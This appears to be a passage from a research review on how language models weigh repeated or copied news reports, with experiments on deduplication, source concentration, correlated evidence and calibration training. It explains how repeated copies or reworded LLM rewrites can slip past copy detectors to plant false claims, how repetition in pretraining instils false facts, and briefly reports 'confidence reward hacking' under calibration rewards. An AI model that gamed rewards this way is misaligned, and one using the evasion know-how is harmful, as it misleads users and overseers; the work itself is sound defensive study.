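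The linked articles formed 12,243 chains, or groups of near-copies. Most chains involved two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 shared a news agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 shared other licensed material, 8 reproduced a press release and one was a republished article. The other 27 were errors because the pages shared only standard text, such as a login notice. Ignoring such text raised the detector's precision from 82% to 97% and left the overall share at 18.9%.

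### What three reprints do to a model's answer

Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat copies as independent confirmation. They wrote claims about invented people so that no model could already know the answer. Four models read short reports from invented outlets and judged each claim true or false. The table shows how many of the 80 false claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
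|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. Three copies of a report greatly increased acceptance by the two smaller models, Llama and phi4. Gemini Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report, and the rise for Gemini Pro could have been due to chance. All four models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the copies made them more likely to accept claims without helping them tell which were true.

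The copies also made the models less likely to express doubt. When phi4 could answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the false claims after one report. After three copies, it labeled 96% of them true.

Llama and phi4 accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three, so acceptance did not simply rise with the number of copies. Prompt length does not explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when seven unrelated reports accompanied the three copies. The outlets' names also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. When the copies were attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted only 55%, perhaps because three rival outlets rarely publish identical text.

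Longer documents from the web produce a similar pattern. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. Separate documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single document changed it in 70% to 77%. Asking the models to reason step by step made almost no difference. But a language model wrote the paraphrases, and earlier research found that models favour text written by other models, so style may account for some of the gap. The effect also weakened when the prompt already contained a document on each side, and the largest model then gave more weight to separate documents than to paraphrases.

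A second source usually also adds a second copy of a claim, so it is hard to know which one a model responds to. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the two. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation. Each table came from an invented source, and the two disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality. Eleven of the models favoured tables from government agencies and newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users.

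The researchers then showed the models a social media user's table twice and a government agency's conflicting table once. Repeating the table added no source, but it shifted the models' answers towards that table by an average of 30 percentage points, enough for every model to favour it over the government's. When the two identical tables came from different users, the shift was 34 points. When the researchers named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table. The second user therefore had little influence unless the text was repeated.

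### Recognising a shared source but not using it

In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, telling models that several reports shared a source made no significant difference to Llama or phi4, while Gemini Pro overcorrected. Gemini Pro had accepted 64% of the claims after a single report, so learning that three reports were really one should have brought it back to about that level. Instead, it accepted none of the claims, true or false. It treated the note as a warning about the story, which protects against false claims but would also block accurate agency reports.

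Copies become harder to handle when their wording and content differ, as they do in medicine, where one drug trial can lead to several papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026), one of the claims was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The models first saw results from a trial called STRIVE. The researchers then tested them in two separate tasks:

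- **Recognition.** The model saw a later analysis of STRIVE and a paper on a different trial, and chose the one that came from an independent study.
- **Weighing evidence.** The model saw the original STRIVE results plus one added paper, judged the claim, and marked whether the new paper was independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 chose correctly in all ten attempts for each of three claims. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it wrongly marked a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each claim. It never counted an extra study in the 45 control attempts, which either repeated the evidence word for word or added nothing.

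Instructing GPT-5.5 to combine evidence by trial reduced its errors on two further claims from four in five attempts to none, and it still counted a paper from a different trial as additional evidence. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, made the error every time even with the instruction. These results come from a handful of medical claims, and repeated attempts at one claim are not separate cases. The recognition task was also easier than weighing evidence, because it asked directly which study was independent. A model weighing evidence has to check for independence without being prompted.

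The same gap appears with flaws in a source's methods. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, an analyst who disagreed with everyone else put customer retention at 49%, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400. That margin is impossible, because a sample of that size has a margin of about two points. When the models reviewed only the analyst's message, each of the six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

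In the full conversation, the models mostly ignored flaws in the statistics. A plausible description of an analyst's method made the analyst much more influential, and valid statistics added further influence. Across three subjects, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Part of that average reflects a lack of skill, because it includes a flaw in marketing data that most models rarely noticed even in isolation. Some models questioned a retention figure in their written reasoning, then relied on it anyway.

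Asking for more scrutiny tended to lower trust in both good and bad statistics. Pradhan and Goley even tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. On a scale where 1 means that the model adopts the analyst's estimate, the checklist lowered the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.39, but it also lowered the influence of valid ones by 0.18. For Qwen 32B, the checklist increased the influence of both.

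Models are better at rejecting an unreliable source when a reliable one contradicts it. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from an encyclopedia to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. They told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. When a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures, OpenAI's o3 got the answer wrong at most 8% of the time in 11 of 12 pairings. When only the unreliable document had an answer, o3 should have replied that it did not know, but it repeated the document's figure at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on this task but still failed 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the type of source. All the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked.

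These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The contrast still matters for censored subjects, because the censor has often removed the reliable document that would have contradicted the official one.

A model may also fail to notice that two names belong to one source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in 53% when the prompt gave its social media handle. A publisher that spreads one story through several accounts could therefore look like several sources to a model, even if it doesn't hide that it runs them all.

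### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model cannot discount copies reliably, a developer can remove them before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulated month of news. A judge model decided which claims to accept, and a small model, the learner, trained on the accepted claims. Each copied lie had one original report and ten reprints. In one condition the judge saw all the reports so far, up to ten. In the other it saw only the earliest report from each chain of copies.

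Showing the judges one report per chain reduced the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points on average. Gemini Flash improved least, because removing copies doesn't help when a judge accepts a claim on the basis of a single report.

Simple counting rules did worse. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims, because many true stories came from one outlet. A rule that required two separate chains still let in 57% of the copied lies. The detector catches a lightly edited reprint 92% of the time, so the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. Any missed reprint looks like a second source, so sending more copies improves an attacker's chances.

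When three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test that compares names, dates, numbers and quotations. It treats the later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of these details are new, because a reporter who covers an event independently usually finds a new witness or figure, while a rewrite mostly keeps the old ones. The test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught just 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source as another outlet, such as an agency story or an interview, because journalists usually add details of their own.

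In a final trial, the researchers inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors on them. The table shows the share of lies that two of the judges accepted.

| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
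| Two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The reprint row overstates how well the method works, because the researchers found those chains with the same text detector that the method uses. The rows for reworded copies do not have this problem. Acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well.

When outlets collude on a false claim but each writes its own article, there is no copy to remove. A government can have the same effect by telling editors what to say and leaving the wording to them. Removing copies should therefore work better against scripted articles, such as those Waight and colleagues traced in Chinese newspapers, than against a press that follows general instructions. It also can't supply an account that nobody was free to publish.

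Schuster and colleagues changed the model instead of the evidence. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-4B, the student, to give the same probabilities as an unchanged copy, the teacher. The teacher's input contained each of two conflicting tables once, while the student's input repeated one of them. The sources were newspapers and private individuals in training, and government agencies and social media users in testing.

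With an added prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. In conflicts between a government agency and a social media user, for example, the effect fell from 33 points to 7. In the main test of source preferences, the student retained 72.5% of the teacher's preference for government information over unattributed information. That preference remains a weakness on subjects where the government repeats its own claims. The experiment repeated tables word for word, so it does not show whether the student would resist paraphrases.

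### From prompts to pretraining

All the experiments on judges put the copies into a prompt, but a corpus affects a model through training, where the pretraining penalty counts every repetition, regardless of who wrote it. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested repetition in training directly in *Layer of Truth*. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 well-established facts. Some passages gave the right answer and others repeated one false alternative, such as hockey players hitting a "ball" instead of a puck. The passages imitated news stories, encyclopedia entries, forum posts and other kinds of writing.

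When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35% throughout. Repetition therefore replaced right answers with wrong ones without making unclear answers more common, so abstentions would have given little warning. The models often switched suddenly after a long period without change. When the researchers asked in Russian, right answers also became rarer, but more of the replies were unclear and fewer gave the false answer. Comparing answers across languages might therefore have revealed some of the damage.

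This training text contained only the tested facts, a far higher concentration than in any commercial corpus, and the models started with the right answers. Krestnikov instead trained small models from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge to counter the errors. When solutions that followed one false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%. Random errors again had less effect. When the text contained four different wrong solutions for each correct one, the correct one still received 36% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the text. Many articles that repeat the same false story should therefore do more damage than the same number of conflicting rumours.

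Repetition may matter less when a model has learned nothing that contradicts the claim. In the simulated month of news, the learner absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim only once. The difference was small because nothing in the learner's earlier training contradicted the lies.

The training experiments support the general finding from prompts that repetition can sway a model without independent evidence, but the details differ. Naphade found that documents in a prompt tended to influence larger models less. In training, however, the largest model that Churina and colleagues tested gave the most false answers under heavy repetition, about 64%. Acceptance dropped between three and ten copies in prompts, but no similar drop is known in training.

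A model reading a prompt can also compare documents side by side and see who published them. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that pretraining text usually lacks publisher labels, and that a model often does not see several documents at once during pretraining. GPT-5.5's ability to recognise two papers from one trial would be of little use under those conditions. Developers therefore can't apply notes and grouping instructions directly to pretraining unless they add source information to the text.

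Removing copies can be applied to language models, since developers already remove some before training. How much this would improve a model's calibration is less clear, because none of these studies compared a model trained on ten reprints of a claim with one trained on ten independent reports of it.

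## How can thin or one-sided coverage be flagged?

Repetition can make a model more confident without adding evidence, so a developer who wants to know which topics have narrow coverage should examine the training text as well as the model. If the corpus is searchable, a program can measure how much text covers a topic, how evenly that text is spread across outlets, and how much the outlets depend on one another. It can also look up who controls them.

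### Counting mentions

A program that read trillions of tokens every time someone asked about a name would be far too slow. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a fast index for counting n-grams, which are runs of consecutive tokens. The index uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. For the text "banana", the sorted list is:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

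Two adjacent entries begin with "an", so "an" occurs twice. In a real corpus, the program finds the first and last matching entries by repeatedly halving the list. A count in RedPajama, an open corpus of over a trillion tokens, takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use such counts to decide when a model should retrieve documents. Their system makes two checks:

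1. Before the model answers, a program counts how often each name in the question appears in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, the system retrieves documents first.
2. After each sentence the model writes, a small model extracts the names that the sentence connects. If no passage of 1,000 tokens contains both names, the system retrieves documents and has the model rewrite the sentence.

In one example, the system had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title is rare, so the system retrieved documents, and the model correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski. It then gave his mother's name as Anna Żuławski. That name never appears together with his in the corpus, so the system searched again and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

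The main tests used OLMo-2, a family of open models with a public training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens. On 1,000 questions that each required several facts, the smallest model got 20.1% right without retrieval and 32.7% with QuCo-RAG. The best competing method, which relied on the model's internal signals, reached 25.3%. Counts from the OLMo-2 corpus also helped models with undisclosed training data, raising GPT-5-chat's score from 50.1% to 59.7%, probably because large web corpora overlap. These counts may be a poor substitute for counts from a model's own training data on topics that one developer covers with licensed newspapers and another with state media.

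Without retrieval, the smallest model got 11% to 13% of questions right when the names in them averaged 50 mentions or fewer, and 23% to 30% when they averaged more. Above 50, extra mentions made no consistent difference. A low count is therefore a useful warning, but the model still got most questions wrong when the count was high.

The second check also misses many errors. In 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets, Min and colleagues found that it flagged only about half of the false sentences. For most of the sentences it missed, the two names appeared together in the corpus but in a different relationship. Searching for the exact claim as well raised detection to about 80% but required 39% to 51% more retrieval. Neither search would catch the restaurant's false opening date of 1890, which the corpus repeats many times.

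Counts can also be too low. If the corpus says "NYC" and the model writes "New York City", the system may treat a true claim as unsupported. *Counting Clues* (2025) points out that even a capital letter or a leading space changes an Infini-gram count. The problem is probably worse for names with several transliterations.

### Counts as predictors of error

QuCo-RAG's scores depend on both the documents it retrieves and the counts that trigger retrieval. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested such counts more directly in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They took questions from three benchmarks and answers from two RedPajama models, then searched 1.3 trillion tokens of the models' training text for runs of one to five tokens from each question and answer.

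On open questions, counts for the question distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The counts did not help when the question came with a passage containing the answer. The average probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness better than the counts did on all three benchmarks.

Adding counts to token probabilities raised the accuracy of a simple classifier slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA, the set with supplied passages. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, accuracy rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, but results varied widely between runs. Some of the signal had nothing to do with coverage. One classifier used counts to isolate 57 wrong answers, and in the examples Zhang and colleagues give, the model had output "Q:" instead of an answer.

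The absence of a phrase from the corpus is also weak evidence that a fact is missing. About 21% of the four-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, and 44% of the five-token sequences, did not appear in the corpus. Some were ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". Searching for names and short phrases should therefore give fewer false alarms than searching for whole sentences.

### Measuring concentration

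A topic may have thousands of mentions that nearly all come from one outlet. If *s* is each outlet's share of the text on the topic, a simple measure of concentration is:

effective number of outlets = 1 ÷ Σ *s*²

Suppose four outlets supply 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the text. The squares of these shares add up to 0.52, so the effective number of outlets is 1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9. If each outlet supplied a quarter of the text, it would be 4.

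Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure competition. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) applies it to online news traffic in 42 countries and reports a median of about 5.8 effective owners per country. Many more companies publish news, but the largest owner typically has 29% of the traffic and the four largest together have 72%.

How concentrated the sources look depends on whether they are measured by tokens or documents, and on whether websites are grouped by owner. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic websites in which eight sites supply 33.4% of the tokens from web pages but only 4.5% of the documents. Token shares are closer to what a model trains on, while document shares better reflect how often an outlet returned to a subject. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) found that news markets looked more concentrated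 when it grouped websites by their direct owners, though less so when it traced those companies to their ultimate owners.

Retrieved text can also be concentrated in a few sources. According to *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), a single domain accounted for 27.1% of the sources in Baidu's AI answers in Chinese. At that share, the effective number of domains cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.271², or about 14, however many other sites Baidu cites. In the same study, the top domain's share in Google's answers was 6.6% in Chinese and 5.5% in English, which suggests that language alone does not explain Baidu's concentration.

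The effective number of outlets is calculated as if outlets were independent. If 100 newspapers each print the same government script once, the effective number is 100, although the script is the only source.

### Discounting dependent reports

To allow for dependence, an analyst needs the correlation between the reports' errors, written ρ. It is 0 if the reports err independently and 1 if they always make the same error. For *n* equally reliable reports:

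effective number of sources = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.8 count as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) derives the formula by splitting each report's error into a part from the shared source and a part the reporter adds. Suppose ten reporters estimate the size of a crowd from one police figure. The police figure has an error variance (average squared error) of 4, and each reporter adds an independent error with a variance of 1, for a total of 5. The correlation between the reports' errors is the shared fraction of the variance, 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Averaging the ten reports shrinks the reporters' part to 0.1 but leaves the shared 4, so the average has a variance of 4.1. It is about as accurate as 5 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 1.2 independent reports.

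Hiring more reporters cannot remove the police's error, so the effective number in this example never exceeds 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. In general, the limit is 1 ÷ ρ. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that a correlation of 0.1 caps the effective number at about ten, whether a researcher runs 100 trials or 1,000.

Even weak dependence between pieces of evidence can change a conclusion. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) considers how political scientists test explanations of events against documents, some of which quote one another. In its main example, the evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 20.67 if the observations are independent, by 13.78 if their correlation is 0.02, and by only 2.21 if it is 0.30.

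The formula is exact only if the errors follow a bell curve and every pair of reports is equally correlated. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36, so it slightly overstates their value.

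Estimating the correlation is harder than applying the formula, but researchers can measure it when they know the correct answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models that judged the same items, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent models.

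Nobody has a reliable answer key for what newspapers report on a censored subject. As a partial solution, *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes grouping sources that share an author or a document history and fitting one correlation within the groups, using separate data with known answers, but it did not test the grouping rule. A developer could also run a copy detector and use the share of articles it links as a rough guide, but that would miss outlets that follow the same instructions in their own words.

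### Sixteen reports from one source or from sixteen

Bara used a computer simulation to test what happens when a program ignores the fact that reports share a source. The program received 16 reports, each giving an estimate of a hidden number, from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 independent sources. It combined them into a range meant to contain the true number 95% of the time. When all 16 reports came from one source, the range contained the true number only 52% of the time if the program treated the reports as independent, and 95% of the time if it used the correct correlation.

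Bara then repeated the test with a small Claude model, which read memos about an invented company and had to combine figures to estimate the company's revenue. The table shows how often the 95% range contained the true revenue.

| Origin of the 16 reports | Program that assumed independence | Program that knew which reports shared a memo |
|---|---|---|
| One memo | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| Sixteen memos | 92.7% | 92.7% |

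The gap narrowed steadily as the number of memos rose, and disappeared when each report had its own memo. The number of reports never changed, so the overconfidence came from ignoring their shared origin. With one memo, even the program given the origins had a success rate below 95%, because the same model tended to make the same mistakes on each reading. Bara estimated the correlation between those reading errors at 0.72, and allowing for it brought the success rate to between 94% and 95%. A program therefore needs an estimate of how strongly the reports depend on each other, as well as a list of their origins.

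One study can also look like several when a program stores evidence as a network of linked facts, because the study's results, conclusion and tables may each connect to the same claim by a separate path. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such networks for 800 invented claims, varying the number of paths and the number of studies separately. The table shows the average probability that three models gave the claims in the test set.

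| Model | One study, one path | One study, five paths | Five studies, five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% |

Qwen3-4B treated four extra paths to one study almost like four extra studies. The other two models became more confident when there were more studies, and less confident when more paths led to the same study. But Qwen3-8B still counted five sources when all five paths led to one study, so asking a model how many sources it has seen would be a poor way to flag thin or one-sided coverage.

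The models could also explore the network themselves, with a limit of six steps. When a claim had one study on each side, extra paths to the supporting study raised the share of steps spent revisiting evidence by 6 to 39 percentage points across the four models tested. Merging equivalent paths in advance eliminated the repeat visits and raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 42.5% to 83.3%. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the model to avoid repeats, it reached 87.1% but often stopped early, finding only 80% of the available studies, compared with 96% after merging.

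### Grouping records before the model reads them

Developers can apply the same idea to documents that a system retrieves. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, assume that an earlier process has already decided which records share a source for the claim in question. Their program then removes exact copies within each group, joins the remaining passages and gives the model one record per group. Keeping only one article from each source could lose details that appear in the others, so the program combines them instead.

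They tested what happens when the grouping is wrong, using four models and yes-or-no questions with evidence on both sides. The 160 words of evidence for one side, and their order, stayed the same:

- **False split.** Dividing text from one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points.
- **False merge.** Combining text from four sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

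Four records also need more headings and labels than one, and these alone might influence a model. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every prompt had six slots and the same length. All 16 effects went in the same direction but were smaller, at 0.6 to 13.3 points, and four could have been due to chance. In another test, with invented product reviews, some effects reversed. Splitting one marketing campaign into four records increased its influence on three models by 10 to 27 points but reduced it on Mistral-7B by 4 points.

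Counting separate reports as one can discard good evidence. Shao and colleagues gave current models two sources with three reports each and told them to count only the earliest report from each source. In one set of problems, reports with the same source label erred independently, so all six deserved full weight. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their probabilities, which had been almost exactly right without it, moved further from the correct ones. A flag should therefore not treat two articles as one merely because they have the same publisher.

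### Why text alone cannot settle it

Liu and colleagues prove that no program can always recover the correct groups from the text. Suppose two newspapers print "The bridge closed on Tuesday". Either each sent a reporter to the bridge, or the second newspaper copied the first. The text is identical in both cases, so a program that reads only the text must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. They also show that recovery is possible exactly when identical texts always have the same grouping.

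Bara calculates how much it can matter whether two reports are independent. Suppose a claim starts at 50% and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both support it. The claim's probability should be 70% if one report copies the other and 84% if they are independent. A program that cannot tell which is true must be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of the two cases.

Similar wording can be a clue that reports share a source, but publishers can change the wording. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by how similar their explanations were. Rewording the explanations changed the program's estimate of the number of sources by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the true number changed it by only 0.04. The rewording was deliberately artificial. A similar program identified the groups in Liu and colleagues' product reviews, but those reviews followed fixed templates. Bylines,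 datelines and licensing records can help when wording doesn't reveal a shared source, unless a publisher has falsified them.

### A worked flag

Suppose a developer wants to know how far to trust a model on the opening of a dam in Turkmenistan. A search of the Turkmen part of the corpus finds 180 mentions of the dam, in 60 articles of similar length.

1. **Volume.** The count is below QuCo-RAG's cutoff of 1,000, so coverage is thin.
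2. **Concentration.** The state news agency published 30 of the articles and three newspapers published 10 each. The effective number of outlets is 1 ÷ (0.5² + 3 × 0.167²) = 3.0.
3. **Dependence.** A copy detector links most of the newspapers' articles to agency reports, so the developer sets the correlation at 0.8. If each outlet's weight equals its share of the text, the effective number of outlets can replace *n* in the correlation formula, which gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.2 effective sources.
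4. **Outlet control.** State Media Monitor lists all four outlets as controlled.

The developer warns of thin coverage when a case has fewer than 1,000 mentions, of few sources when it has fewer than two effective sources, and of state control when state-controlled outlets supply more than half of the text. The table shows how these rules apply to the dam and three other invented cases.

| Topic | Mentions | Effective outlets | Correlation | Effective sources | Controlled share | Warnings |
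|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dam's opening, in Turkmen | 180 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 100% | Thin, few sources, state control |
| Gold's melting point, in English | 60,000 | 400 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1% | Few sources |
| A council election, in Māori | 150 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0% | Thin, few sources |
| Bridge safety, in a private press that fears the ministry | 5,000 | 40 | 0.05 | 14 | 10% | None |

The warning about gold is a false alarm. Most of the pages copy a few reference tables, so they aren't independent, but laboratories have checked the figure many times and anyone can publish a different one. A model that lowered its confidence whenever the effective number of sources was small would be underconfident about some of the best-established facts. Lowering confidence only when there is also a warning of state control would fix this case in English, but not in a language where the government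 publishes most of the textbooks. The developer could apply that warning only to subjects on which the government has a reason to mislead, but someone would have to decide which subjects those are.

In the Māori example, one independent broadcaster supplies 90% of the text. The warnings about thin coverage and very few sources are correct, and if the broadcaster misreported the result, little else in the corpus would correct it. But it would be wrong to infer that the coverage is slanted. The cutoff of 1,000 mentions is also too high for such a small language, because nearly every local topic would fall below it. Comparing the election with similar elections in the same language would be more informative. Combining the warnings into one score would hide the difference between this case and the dam.

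The flag misses the one-sided coverage of the bridges. Each newspaper writes its own articles, so the detector finds few copies and the correlation looks low, even though all the newspapers omit the same failures. If an engineering firm's records revealed those omissions, the developer might raise the estimated correlation from 0.05 to 0.8, which would reduce the effective number of sources from 14 to 1.2.

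## What training could make a model less confident on the right topics?

Developers can use a flag to see that coverage of a topic rests on few sources, but the flag doesn't change how confident the model is. Training can, but it has to be selective. If a model is 80% confident about both a well-documented bridge and one whose coverage was censored, it needs training that makes it less confident about the second than the first. The label smoothing that Huang and colleagues tested discourages extreme confidence on every question, while distillation can weaken the effect of repetition and consistency training can spread shared errors.

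### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, however confident it was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

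reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

An answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 0.2 confidence scores only −0.04.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when it states exactly *p* as its confidence. That expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². An answer that is right 80% of the time gets an average reward of 0.64, and one that is right half the time gets 0.25, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

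Other penalties can break this link. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence receives −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence receives 0. Rewarding calibration alone has a similar flaw, because a model can always score well by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which studies a wider family of such rewards, reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that optimising the confidence separately from the answer can avoid the conflict. The confidence then settles at the model's average success rate on the question.

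Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model often had to recognise that evidence was missing. The last two columns of the table show average results on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

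| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. The reward mattered more than the prompt. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without writing such an analysis.

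On the other question sets, RLCR more than halved the error of ordinary reinforcement learning, but its error was still large, at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 100%. A developer who trained a model on trivia and hoped it would be well calibrated on censored politics would be relying on the weakest part of these results.

### Training confidence to follow the evidence

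A model can be calibrated on average even if its confidence doesn't depend on the evidence it has. Suppose it answers each question twice, once with the decisive document and once without, and is always right with the document and always wrong without it. If it states 50% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding whether to look for more evidence.

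Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, address this with a method called SuffiCE:

1. Take a question with a known answer and make several versions of it, each with a different subset of the evidence.
2. Have an unchanged copy of the model answer each version ten times, and record the share of right answers.
3. Ask a second copy, before it answers, to choose between "answer now" and "seek more information". The probability it gives to "answer now" is its confidence.
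4. Train the second copy until that probability matches the recorded share.

The SuffiCE experiments used 200 emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, 209 cases based on American medical licensing questions, and 280 questions that each required three Wikipedia paragraphs. Across four models, SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the untrained confidence. It also beat a simple rescaling of that confidence by 5% to 28%. Unlike rescaling, SuffiCE can change which questions the model is more confident about, and it raised AUROC by up to 0.16.

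The table shows one model's results for a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray shows a blockage, but only a biopsy identifies its cause.

| Evidence | Right answers in ten attempts | Confidence before training | Confidence after SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

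Relevant text can raise a model's confidence without making an answer possible. On the Wikipedia questions where each step depended on the one before, the untrained model was 71% confident after seeing the first two paragraphs but answered correctly only 6% of the time. SuffiCE lowered that confidence to 16%. Training only on questions with complete evidence worked less well on all three datasets, so a developer who wants a model to recognise when evidence is missing should also train it on questions with incomplete evidence.

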